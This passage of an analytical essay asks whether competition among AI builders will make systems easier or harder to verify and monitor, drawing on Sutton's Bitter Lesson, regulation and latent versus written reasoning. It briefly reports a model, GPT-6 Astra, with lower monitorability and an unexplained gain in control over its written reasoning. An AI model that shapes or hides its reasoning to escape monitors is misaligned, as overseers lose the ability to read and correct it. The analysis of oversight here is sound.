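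The row for formal verification matters most. Researchers have proved properties of small networks and of decision trees copied from game-playing agents, but they can't do anything comparable for a large language model. The second change, to language models, helped oversight by making it easier to give instructions and watch for trouble, but it made proof harder.

The two changes were also far from independent. Language models inherited unreadable weights from earlier neural networks, and their written reasoning was an improvement because earlier agents offered nothing similar. If language models had replaced expert systems directly, people would probably call that change another loss. People also chose these examples in hindsight because they were striking, so the sample may leave out changes that made little difference.

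The reasons why builders changed methods are a better basis for a forecast than a count of the results.

### Selection for capability

The best-known account of why methods change is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers repeatedly build what they know into a system. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the system.

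His first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and simple geometric shapes, but have since replaced those methods with neural networks.

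Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the means of discovering them. He agrees with Byrnes and 1a3orn on this point, although he was writing about what works rather than about safety.

If selection for capability is the main cause, builders will adopt the next method when it performs better for the same money, regardless of its effect on verification. That method could still be easier to inspect than today's if it made more use of search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. A chess program can print the line of moves behind its choice, whereas learning, the other method, stores its results in weights that are hard to read.

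Sutton's examples come from games and perception. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprints Sutton's essay and accepts that scale keeps outperforming other approaches, but asks for what range of problems this holds. The pneumonia records seem to fall outside that range, since a readable model gave up very little accuracy on them. Business logic, where companies kept using rules, seems to fall outside it too. In collision avoidance, engineers turned to neural networks to save memory, which is nearly the opposite of having computation to spare.

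Sutton expects built-in human knowledge to help at first, so an early success for it would not count against him. A system that relied on such knowledge and kept its lead in a broad field for many years as computing became cheaper would be good evidence against him. Evidence that builders do not select for capability would have to include cases in which they gave up a large advantage to keep a system readable. Of the teams behind these systems, only the pneumonia team gave up any advantage for this reason, and the advantage was small.

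### Demand from regulators and buyers

Regulators and customers can change what counts as the best method. If buyers refuse any system without a proof, a slightly weaker system with one will sell better. On this account, readable or provable parts should survive longest where someone has to approve a system before use.

Aviation fits this prediction fairly well, since the US authority adopted a formal specification for TCAS II. But strict approval made new hardware expensive to certify, which led engineers to experiment with networks that were harder to verify than the table the networks imitated. Strict regulation of one part of a system can therefore make another part harder to verify.

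Cars fit this pattern less well. The new UN rules for automated driving allow any technology with good enough evidence, so a manufacturer gains nothing from readable code unless it makes the evidence cheaper to produce. Tesla replaced its planning code while a human driver was still legally responsible for supervising the car. Digital likewise relied on people to check XCON's diagrams. Buyers evidently accept an unverified system if someone is there to catch its mistakes.

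Demand for assurance would seem a weak cause if regulators of aircraft or medical devices began approving end-to-end networks on test results alone, or if readable products sold no better in regulated markets than elsewhere. It would seem a strong cause if a leading developer withheld a more capable design mainly because nobody could monitor it. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra despite its lower monitorability suggests the cause is weak, though the company had other evidence that the model was safer than its predecessor.

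### Whether the best representation is one people can read

Whether selection for capability makes AI easier or harder to check depends on the form in which the most capable systems store their knowledge and do their intermediate work. In the 1970s, developers had little data and slow computers, so the practical way to get medical knowledge into a program was to have specialists put it into words. The resulting rules were readable because each one came from a person.

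Large datasets removed the need for handwritten rules in image and speech recognition, and the resulting systems were no longer readable. Language models then brought back readable intermediate steps without bringing back the rules. Developers trained them on human writing because there was so much of it, and the models turned out to solve harder problems when they wrote out their steps. On this account, the second change favoured readability because the most useful medium for the models' work happened to be a language that people already knew.

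On this account, if models can do more by passing vectors between steps, competition will favour latent reasoning, and monitors will have less to read. If models can do more by writing programs and proofs that a machine checks, the same competition will make a larger share of their work verifiable. Builders may choose checked work even if they don't care about safety, because a proof checker gives the model exact feedback on which attempts failed. A system could also do both, reasoning in vectors and producing a proof at the end. People could then verify the result but would know less about what else the system had considered.

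The account would be wrong if text kept its lead after developers had seriously tried the alternatives. Written steps might have lasting advantages for a machine too, since a model can reread them, pass them to another model and correct a single line. The account would also be wrong if readable reasoning disappeared even though it performed just as well, which would suggest that cost or the side effects of training had caused the loss. Astra's unexplained gain in control over its written reasoning may be such a case.

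A fair test would compare a model that reasons in text with one that reasons in vectors, using the same training data and computing budget. Existing comparisons of looped and ordinary models do not meet this standard. Until someone runs such a test at large scale, a forecaster using this account can say what to look for but has little basis for a probability far from one half.
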